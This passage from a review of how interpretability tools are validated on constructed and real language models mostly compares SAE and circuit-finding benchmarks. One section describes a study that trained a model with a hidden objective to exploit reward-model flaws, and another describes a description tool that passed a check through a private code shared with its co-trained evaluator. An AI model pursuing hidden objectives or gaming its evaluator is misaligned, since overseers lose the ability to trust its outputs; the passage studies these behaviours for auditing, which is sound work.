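Korznikov and colleagues also asked a language model to describe what activates each latent, and tested whether a second model could use the description to predict when the latent would be active. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88.

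Their conclusion that their baselines match fully trained SAEs overstates the result. Their headline comparison uses whichever baseline is best on each measure, but no single baseline does well on all of them. In their significance tests across several layers and models, the fully trained SAEs were better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

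The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random. Its latents may have partly learned real features, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to the starting direction. Much of this objection doesn't apply to a stricter version with the limit at 0.95. The similarity with such a feature then can't exceed about 0.31, and the editing score was still 0.68.

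Because the gaps are small, a high score still doesn't prove that an SAE has found a model's features. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will match almost any given concept by chance. An SAE should at least beat these baselines clearly, and its lead over them is more informative than its score.

TopK recovered features well in the synthetic test, but on Gemma-2 it didn't clearly beat its frozen versions either. This doesn't seem to justify Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that TopK's success was an artefact of the synthetic setup. If the measures used on real models can't detect whether an SAE has found the true features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them.

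### Testing the scores in SAEBench

Most comparisons of SAEs on language models now use SAEBench, a collection of measures that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin checked six of them. He first scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the scores was noise. From this he calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, if each is scored once, for the difference to be statistically reliable.

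| Measure | What it tests | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, one latent | Whether a latent identifies a concept, over 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | The same, over 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | Whether a description predicts when a latent is active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, overall | Whether changing latents changes one fact but not others | 0.706 | 0.004 |
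| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 500 latents | Whether switching off latents removes a classifier's bias | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 50 latents | Whether switching off latents harms one classifier but not related ones | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. On sparse probing, the fully trained SAE beat the random baseline with a frozen decoder by only 0.03. If the noise was similar in that comparison, a single run could not have separated the two, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs.

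Chanin then scored SAEs repeatedly during training. With 500 latents switched off, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, as though training made the SAEs worse. He also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs. Developers usually have to choose between similar versions like these, so some published improvements may be noise.

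A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin tested for this by training 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's artificial activations, where he could calculate how well each one had recovered the features. He added a perfect SAE made from the true features and three deliberately damaged ones, then created artificial versions of the probing, SCR and TPP tasks. When many latents were switched off, SCR was negatively correlated with true quality, so SAEs with higher scores tended to be worse.

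Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP, and found sae-probes the most reliable of the six. Known features made it possible to test the scores that people use on real models, as well as the SAEs themselves. But artificial activations can't be used to test automated interpretation, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model.

### Interchange intervention accuracy and the carried one

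The second track of MIB, which Mueller and colleagues call causal variable localisation, tests features by changing them inside a language model. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm for a task, and a tool has to find the features that hold one of the algorithm's variables. As in the XOR experiments by Méloux and colleagues, the score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree.

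Suppose the proposed algorithm for addition carries a one when the units add up to ten or more, and a tool picks out features that supposedly represent the carry. Testing whether they do takes three steps.

1. **Run the algorithm on 17 + 25.** The units are 7 and 5, so it carries 1 and gives 42.
2. **Take the carry from 30 + 47.** The units are 0 and 7, so the carry is 0. Putting this 0 into the first sum gives 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 tens and leaves 2 units, so the algorithm now gives 32.
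3. **Make the same change in the language model.** Run it on 17 + 25, but give the chosen features the values they take on 30 + 47. The test counts as a success if the model also answers 32.

A success is fairly strong evidence because 32 is the wrong answer to both sums, and a model would be unlikely to give it unless the change had affected something like a carry.

Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of finding the features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is supervised, meaning that it uses the proposed algorithm to learn directions for the variable that make the interventions succeed. The other methods learn which existing units to swap. These units can be neurons (here, single dimensions of the activation), SAE latents or principal components (the directions in which activations vary most). As a baseline, the researchers also swapped the entire activation.

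The table gives average percent accuracy over the layers of Llama-3.1. The country and language columns come from RAVEL, a dataset of questions about facts such as a city's country or language. The answer's position is a variable in the multiple-choice task.

| Method | Country | Language | Answer's position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 58 | 63 | 77 | 54 |
| Neurons | 53 | 58 | 66 | 47 |
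| SAE latents | 50 | 55 | 58 | 38 |
| Principal components | 48 | 53 | 53 | 37 |
| Entire activation | 47 | 47 | 46 | 35 |

DAS did best on all four variables, and SAE latents did slightly worse than neurons. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features, which are supposed to be better units of analysis than neurons, are no better. DAS has an advantage because it trains new directions for each variable, while the SAEs had been trained earlier on general text. That doesn't explain why SAE latents did no better than neurons, because the neurons weren't trained for each variable either, and the method for choosing which units to swap was the same for both.

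The poor results for the carry are harder to interpret. On Gemma-2, every method performed at about chance level. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a carry variable at all, or may store it in a form that directions can't capture. If they don't have one, the tools were right not to find it. Testing a tool on a compiled addition program would show whether it can find a carry that is known to be there, but not whether Llama has one.

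Arad and colleagues report that only one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered this track in the 2025 shared task. The team submitted two extensions of DAS that add non-linear functions, so the features don't have to be simple directions. On Llama, the simpler extension raised accuracy from 58% to 70% for country and from 63% to 72% for language. For the carry, its accuracy was 53%, about the same as the 54% for ordinary DAS.

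Arad and colleagues warn that a very flexible method may find variables that the model doesn't have. For example, the method itself could learn to compute the carry from the digits, and would then seem to have located a carry in the model. The simpler extension has less freedom to do this and scored about as well on RAVEL, which is mildly reassuring, but Arad and colleagues still want further checks.

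### Language models with planted behaviours

Training a behaviour into a full-sized language model gives researchers a known target in a realistic setting. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws, and it went on to exploit others that the training had not rewarded. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three worked out its hidden objective. The fourth could prompt the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

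The successful teams used SAEs, but also searched the training data and tried to elicit revealing behavior from the model. The result therefore shows that an audit combining these methods can work, but not how much the SAEs contributed. It also covers only one model and four teams.

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, too. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied models given extra training on a narrow subject. They compared each model's activations with those of the original on the first few tokens of unrelated text. When they added the average difference to the finetuned model's activations as it wrote, its output resembled the extra training data. This worked across several model families, with sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

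A tool could therefore do well on such a model by detecting traces of the extra training, which might be absent if the model had developed the same behaviour during ordinary training. Mixing ordinary text into the extra training data largely removed these traces, so researchers can make the test harder this way.

Even without these traces, researchers who plant a behaviour in a model don't know the mechanism that produces it. If an auditor reports that the model exploits flaws in reward models, they can mark the answer right or wrong. But if the auditor adds that a particular SAE latent causes this behaviour, they have no known answer to compare it with and have to test the claim by intervening on the latent, as they would in any other real model.

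## How to combine the two kinds of test

The people who built the main constructed models suggest two rules for interpreting the results. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on a compiled model as a minimum requirement for a tool. Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case analysis, by which they mean that a tool that fails on it will also fail on state-of-the-art language models.

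The minimum-bar rule limits what researchers can conclude when a tool passes a test, and it is easy to accept. If the worst-case rule were true, researchers could reject a tool for failing a low-compute test on a tiny model.

### When a failure counts against a tool

The worst-case rule assumes that whatever makes a small model hard for a tool is also present in a large one. But a small model can have difficulties of its own, such as the very small gradients in the InterpBench models. It can also lack something a tool needs, as Lindner and colleagues concede.

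Gupta and colleagues seem to accept this, since they left sparse autoencoders (SAEs) out of their comparison. If an SAE had failed on their models, which have so few features, they would presumably not have concluded that SAEs fail on language models. So the rule should apply only when the test model contains whatever the tool is designed to use.

A tool can also fail a test because the inputs don't reveal the answer. *AllotNet* (2026), which checks a model of moral judgements about humanitarian aid on an artificial population, notes that other fields have long used tests with planted answers. It adds that in some of these problems the signal is too weak for any method to recover the planted structure. Something similar could happen with a compiled model. If `frac_prevs` were run only on rows of "x", then `is_x` and `frac_prevs` would both be 1 at every position, and nothing in the activations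 would distinguish them. Before blaming a tool, a researcher should check that some method, however slow, can find the answer from the same inputs.

### How much a pass or a failure should change our minds

This invented example shows how the two rules fit together. Suppose 500 of 1,000 tools work on real models. Those 500 pass a test on compiled models 95% of the time, and the other 500 pass 60% of the time.

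| | Pass the compiled test | Fail it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tools that work on real models | 475 | 25 |
| 500 tools that don't | 300 | 200 |

Of the 775 tools that pass, 475 work, so a pass raises the probability that a tool works from 0.5 to about 0.61. Of the 225 that fail, only 25 work, so a failure lowers it to about 0.11. The same calculation as a formula is

P(works | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61

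With these numbers, both rules are roughly right, since a pass is weak evidence and a failure is strong evidence. But a failure is strong evidence only if working tools almost always pass. Suppose they pass only 70% of the time, because some peculiarity of the test model makes good tools fail. Then 150 working tools fail along with the 200 others, so a failure lowers the probability that a tool works only to about 0.43, and rejecting every tool that failed would discard many good ones.

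The value of a pass depends mostly on what fraction of bad tools also pass. If only 20% of them passed a harder test, and working tools still passed 95% of the time, a pass would raise the probability that a tool works to about 0.83. Repeating the same kind of test helps less. A second pass at the original rates would raise the probability from 0.61 to 0.71, but only if the two results were independent. Two Tracr models both have separate dimensions and empty layers, so a tool that exploits these features will probably pass on both.

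Nobody has measured these rates properly, but the scores that Mueller and colleagues published for indirect object identification (IOI) allow a rough count. Here, a tool passes if its edge AUROC on the known circuit is at least 0.7, and it works if its CMD on a language model is at most 0.1. On GPT-2 small, four of the five tools that worked had passed, and so had three of the five that didn't work. On Qwen-2.5, all three tools that worked had passed, and so had four of the seven that didn't. These counts are inconclusive because the cutoffs are arbitrary and the tools are few and closely related, but they suggest that a 60% pass rate for tools that don't work is plausible.

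### The four combinations of results

In the next table, a tool passes on real models if its circuits are faithful on new prompts and clearly better than random circuits of the same size.

| Constructed models | Real models | What the results justify | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Using the tool on similar models and tasks, while treating each circuit as a hypothesis | Try constructed models with backup components or several tasks |
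| Pass | Fail | Saying that the tool can find simple mechanisms, but not relying on it for language models | Add one realistic property at a time to a constructed model until the tool fails |
| Fail | Pass | Using the tool to find parts that affect behaviour, but not claiming that they are the mechanism | Look at which edges it got wrong, then train the same program into a model by another method |
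| Fail | Fail | Not using the tool | Check the code and the answer key, then try the smallest model on which it fails |

Exact edge patching failed on the known circuit but did very well on GPT-2 small. When the two tests disagree like this, the check on the real model may be wrong, even though that is the kind of model people care about.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) gives an example with a different kind of tool, which describes activations in words by filling in a fixed set of slots. A small version of this tool passed a check of whether its statements were grounded in the activations, with scores from 0.71 to 0.86. The activations came from synthetic data with known correct descriptions, which showed that many of the statements were false. For slots whose content was only partly recoverable from the activations, the tool was right 15% to 26% of the time. It had developed a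 private code with the evaluator trained alongside it, so false statements could still carry information. When an independently trained evaluator replaced that one, the scores for slots with codes fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while the scores for true claims held up.

The known answers exposed the fault in the original check, but the improved check doesn't need them, so researchers could then use it on real models.

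### Step 1: State the claim and its level of detail

Information flow routes are a good tool to illustrate the rest of the procedure because they did reasonably well on MIB's known circuit and badly on most of its language models.

The method's scores could support the claim that a lot of information flows along an edge, or the claim that the model needs the edge to choose the right name. MIB tests the second claim, although the method was not designed around a choice between two names. This test is fair if people want to use the method to find the IOI circuit, but they should state that purpose before running it.

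*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation from any interpretability method as a simpler model that stands in for the network. It recommends that researchers specify which causal question the explanation answers and how they will measure its errors.

The claim should also specify whether the tool finds components or the edges between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that most studies keep every outgoing connection of the components a tool selects. This test is easier to pass than one that keeps only the edges the tool reported, because the components can use connections the tool never found. If a tool claims to find edges, the test should keep only those edges.

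Researchers should write the answer key at this stage, including any alternative explanations they will accept as equally good and the kind of ablation the key assumes. *AllotNet* compares writing the key first to pre-registration, where researchers commit to an analysis before they see the results.

### Step 2: Test on compiled models, with random controls

Information flow routes are simple enough to work out by hand on the compiled `frac_prevs` model. For the input "x a c x", the embedding writes three 1s at every token, for the token, its position and the constant. At the last token, MLP 1 adds a 1 for `is_x` and Attention 2 adds 1/2 for `frac_prevs`, so the numbers that reach the output add up to 4.5. The embedding gets 3/4.5, or 67%, of the credit for what the output reads. MLP 1 gets 22% and Attention 2 gets 11%, even though the model's answer comes entirely from Attention 2.

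The next table gives the average scores over the four tokens, leaving out Attention 1 as before.

| Edge | In the true circuit? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| embedding → MLP 1 | yes | 100% |
| embedding → Attention 2 | yes | 88% |
| embedding → MLP 2 | no | 76% |
| embedding → output | no | 76% |
| Attention 2 → output | yes | 14% |
| Attention 2 → MLP 2 | no | 14% |
| MLP 1 → Attention 2 | yes | 13% |
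| MLP 1 → MLP 2 | no | 11% |
| MLP 1 → output | no | 11% |
| MLP 2 → output | no | 0% |

The edge AUROC is 0.77, but it falls to 0.64 if the answer key excludes the edge that carries positions. The key should exclude that edge when ablation uses values from other inputs.

Even the 0.77 is weak evidence, because with only ten edges, random scores would beat it about 9% of the time. A researcher should therefore run the tool on many programs and compare it with many sets of random scores on each. Mueller and colleagues averaged their random baseline over three seeds, but on models this small, using thousands would take almost no compute.

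The individual errors are more informative than the average. Two false edges from the embedding score far higher than the two edges that carry the program's computed variables. The method measures how much information reaches a component but not whether the component uses it, which fits the earlier explanation of why it does badly on language models.

### Step 3: Repeat on rotated and compressed versions

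Rotating the residual stream leaves the computation unchanged, so it should not change a tool's result. Information flow routes fail this test because they add up absolute values along each dimension.

Suppose one component writes (1, 1) and another writes (1.5, 0). The receiving component reads their sum, (2.5, 1), and the method gives the two edges 57% and 43%. After a 45-degree rotation, the components write about (0, 1.41) and (1.06, 1.06), and the edges get 40% and 60%. The order has reversed, although the model's behaviour is the same. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this problem because it multiplies a difference in activations by a gradient, and rotating both leaves the result unchanged.

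Compression is a harder test, but the researcher first has to check that the compressed model still follows the program, which `sort_unique` did not.

### Step 4: Move to semi-synthetic models

Semi-synthetic models test whether a tool works on trained weights. MIB has only one such model, so researchers should also test the tool on the InterpBench models, and ideally on models that learned the same programs by a different training method.

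This is also the last stage at which researchers can measure completeness directly. Mueller and colleagues say they included a model with a known circuit partly for this reason. Removing the circuit from a real model is a poor test of completeness, because removing only part of it can also ruin performance.

### Step 5: Freeze the settings

A tool's name doesn't specify all its settings. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues usually built a circuit from the highest-scoring edges. For information flow routes, they had to search backwards from the output and add one connected edge at a time, because the scores of all the edges into a component add up to 1. In the `frac_prevs` table, for example, the edge from the embedding to MLP 1 gets 100% only because MLP 1 has no other source.

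They also ranked edges by signed value when calculating CPR and by absolute value when calculating CMD. These choices are sensible for the two measures, but the same tool then produces a different circuit for each. Someone who chose between such options after seeing the results could make a tool look better than it is.

The researcher should therefore fix the settings before looking at any test results from real models. Tan and colleagues do this within constructed models by choosing their settings on one set and reporting scores on another. Some settings can't carry over unchanged, because the right number of examples for a tiny model may be wrong for Llama. For these, the researcher can fix the rule for choosing the setting instead. Mueller and colleagues, for example, chose the penalty strength for uniform gradient sampling (UGS) from six values by performance on a validation set.

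### Step 6: Test on several real models

A test on a real model should begin by checking that the model can do the task. The toolkit by Seth and colleagues grades a dataset green, yellow or red before the search for a circuit begins. The grade depends on, among other things, how often the model answers correctly and whether the gap between the two answers is large enough to measure.

Researchers should fix the counterfactuals in advance and use new prompts for the final test. MIB divides the 43 sentence templates, the names and the objects for IOI between the training, validation and test sets. In its circuit track, the counterfactual replaces the repeated name with a third one, so "Nick and John ... Nick offered a nail to" becomes "Nick and John ... Bob offered a nail to".

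On the private test set, information flow routes had CMDs of 0.43 on GPT-2 small, 0.70 on Qwen, 0.75 on Gemma and 0.89 on Llama. These are close to the public scores, so the tool's failure doesn't depend on particular names.

New prompts made much more difference on the harder science questions in Llama. There, the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs had a CPR of 0.98 on the public test set but 0.31 on the private one, where random scores got 0.25. Several other tools' CPRs fell in the same way, yet their CMDs hardly changed. It would be worth checking the evaluation for errors before drawing any conclusion about the tools. The public scores alone would not have shown the need for this check.

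One measure is not enough either. Seth and colleagues recommend six checks:

- patching everything outside the circuit with values from a contrasting input
- ablating everything outside it with zeros or averages
- finding the circuit again on different samples and comparing the results
- rewording the prompts or adding an irrelevant sentence
- comparing the circuit with random circuits of the same size, and with circuits made from the largest weights
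- trying the circuit on a related task, such as a two-sentence version of IOI

These checks catch different problems, but none of them uses a known answer. The toolkit labels a circuit-finding method "stable" if it has been tested on the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and "research" if it has been validated only on IOI in GPT-2. This distinction is sensible because results on GPT-2 small were so misleading about exact patching. But neither label requires a test on a model with a known circuit.

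### Step 7: Take disagreements back to a constructed model

Information flow routes passed on MIB's constructed model but failed on most real ones, so the next experiment should isolate a possible cause. Based on the compiled test, one possible cause is irrelevant information. A researcher could easily check this by adding a component to `frac_prevs` that writes a constant 10 into a dimension nothing reads. At the last token, the method would give this component 69% of the credit for the output, and Attention 2's share would fall from 11% to 3%.

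This result shows that irrelevant information can mislead the method, but not that it explains the results on Llama. For stronger evidence, a researcher could train several versions of the constructed IOI model, each with the same IOI circuit but a different number of additional tasks, as Anders and Garriga-Alonso did with brackets and letters. If the method's edge AUROC fell as the number of tasks rose, while EAP's stayed the same, the explanation would look likely. If both stayed the same, the researcher would have to test another explanation, such as layer normalisation.

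Sometimes even a semi-synthetic model leaves it unclear whether the tool or the training failed. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, had this problem when it tested a measure on models trained on an artificial language. It then ran the same analysis 252,000 times on representations generated with chosen values, without using a model. When the true value of a component was 0, the analysis wrongly flagged it in 5% of runs. When the true value was 0.03, the analysis flagged it in every run and measured 0.032 on average. These results made it much less likely that a strange result on a trained model was caused by the measure.

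### What the steps cost

| Step | Published costs | Published work that does it |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | None in computing time | Mueller and colleagues separate two goals and fix the counterfactuals |
| Compiled models with random controls | Little computing time, but people have to write and check the programs | Earlier tests of ACDC and Edge Pruning used compiled models |
| Rotation and compression | 1 to 4 hours on two CPU cores to compress one model | Lindner and colleagues compressed models, but not to compare tools |
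| Semi-synthetic models | Usually 1 to 8 hours on one A6000 graphics card per InterpBench model, and 70 hours on one H100 for MIB's IOI model | Gupta and colleagues, Mueller and colleagues, Tan and colleagues |
| Freeze the settings | The cost of tuning on separate data | Tan and colleagues; MIB provides validation data |
| Several real models | From minutes to over a week, depending on the tool | Mueller and colleagues |
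| Return to a constructed model | About the same as training a new semi-synthetic model | *Everyone Was Right*, for a measure of representations |

Training a usable model usually takes more than one attempt, because only about one in four of the new models Tan and colleagues tried to train was usable. If each attempt took 1 to 8 hours, a usable model would take roughly 4 to 30 hours. However, the InterpBench models are free to download, so most researchers don't need to train their own until the last step.

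On real models, the choice of tool has the most effect on how much compute a test needs. Exact patching and ACDC need a separate run for each edge they test, while EAP needs only a few runs in total. With the five steps that Mueller and colleagues used, EAP-IG needs about five times as many runs as EAP if it blends inputs. If it blends activations, it needs about 60 times as many on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They left out any method that took more than a week, and UGS needed too much memory to run on the larger models, even with an 80-gigabyte graphics card.

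The steps that take the least work come first. This order is useful because the hand calculation on `frac_prevs` had already exposed what is probably the most important weakness of information flow routes. None of the work in the table follows all seven steps for a single tool. MIB comes closest, but it has only one constructed model and doesn't return to that model to explain the disagreements it found.

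### Who would skip some of the steps

Some researchers would think much of this is unnecessary. The Google DeepMind team would probably go straight to a useful task on a current model. That approach is reasonable as long as nobody claims to have explained the mechanism.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes continuing concerns that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to naturally trained transformers. This is a good reason to continue past step 4, but a weaker reason to skip steps 2 to 4, because a test can expose a specific mistake even if its scores are poor predictors of results on real models.

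Researchers also disagree about comparing circuits by their overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work which found that moderate overlap between two circuits doesn't predict faithfulness, so it warned against substituting one for the other. Seth and colleagues include overlap among their six checks, but the two positions are compatible because they use it to see whether a tool gives the same answer twice. A tool could give the same wrong answer both times, and only overlap with a known circuit shows whether the answer is correct.

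Lindner and colleagues suggest a test that would use compiled and trained weights in the same network. If an explanation of part of a trained model is precise enough to write as a program, a researcher could compile the program and substitute the result for that part. Neel Nanda and colleagues did something similar by hand in 2023, with a small transformer that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They replaced some of its components with idealised versions of what they thought those components computed, and the model's performance improved. Tracr would need changes before it could compile only part of a model. The test also can't distinguish between two programs that give the same outputs, so it would show that the explanation is right about what a component outputs, but not necessarily about how the component produces it.
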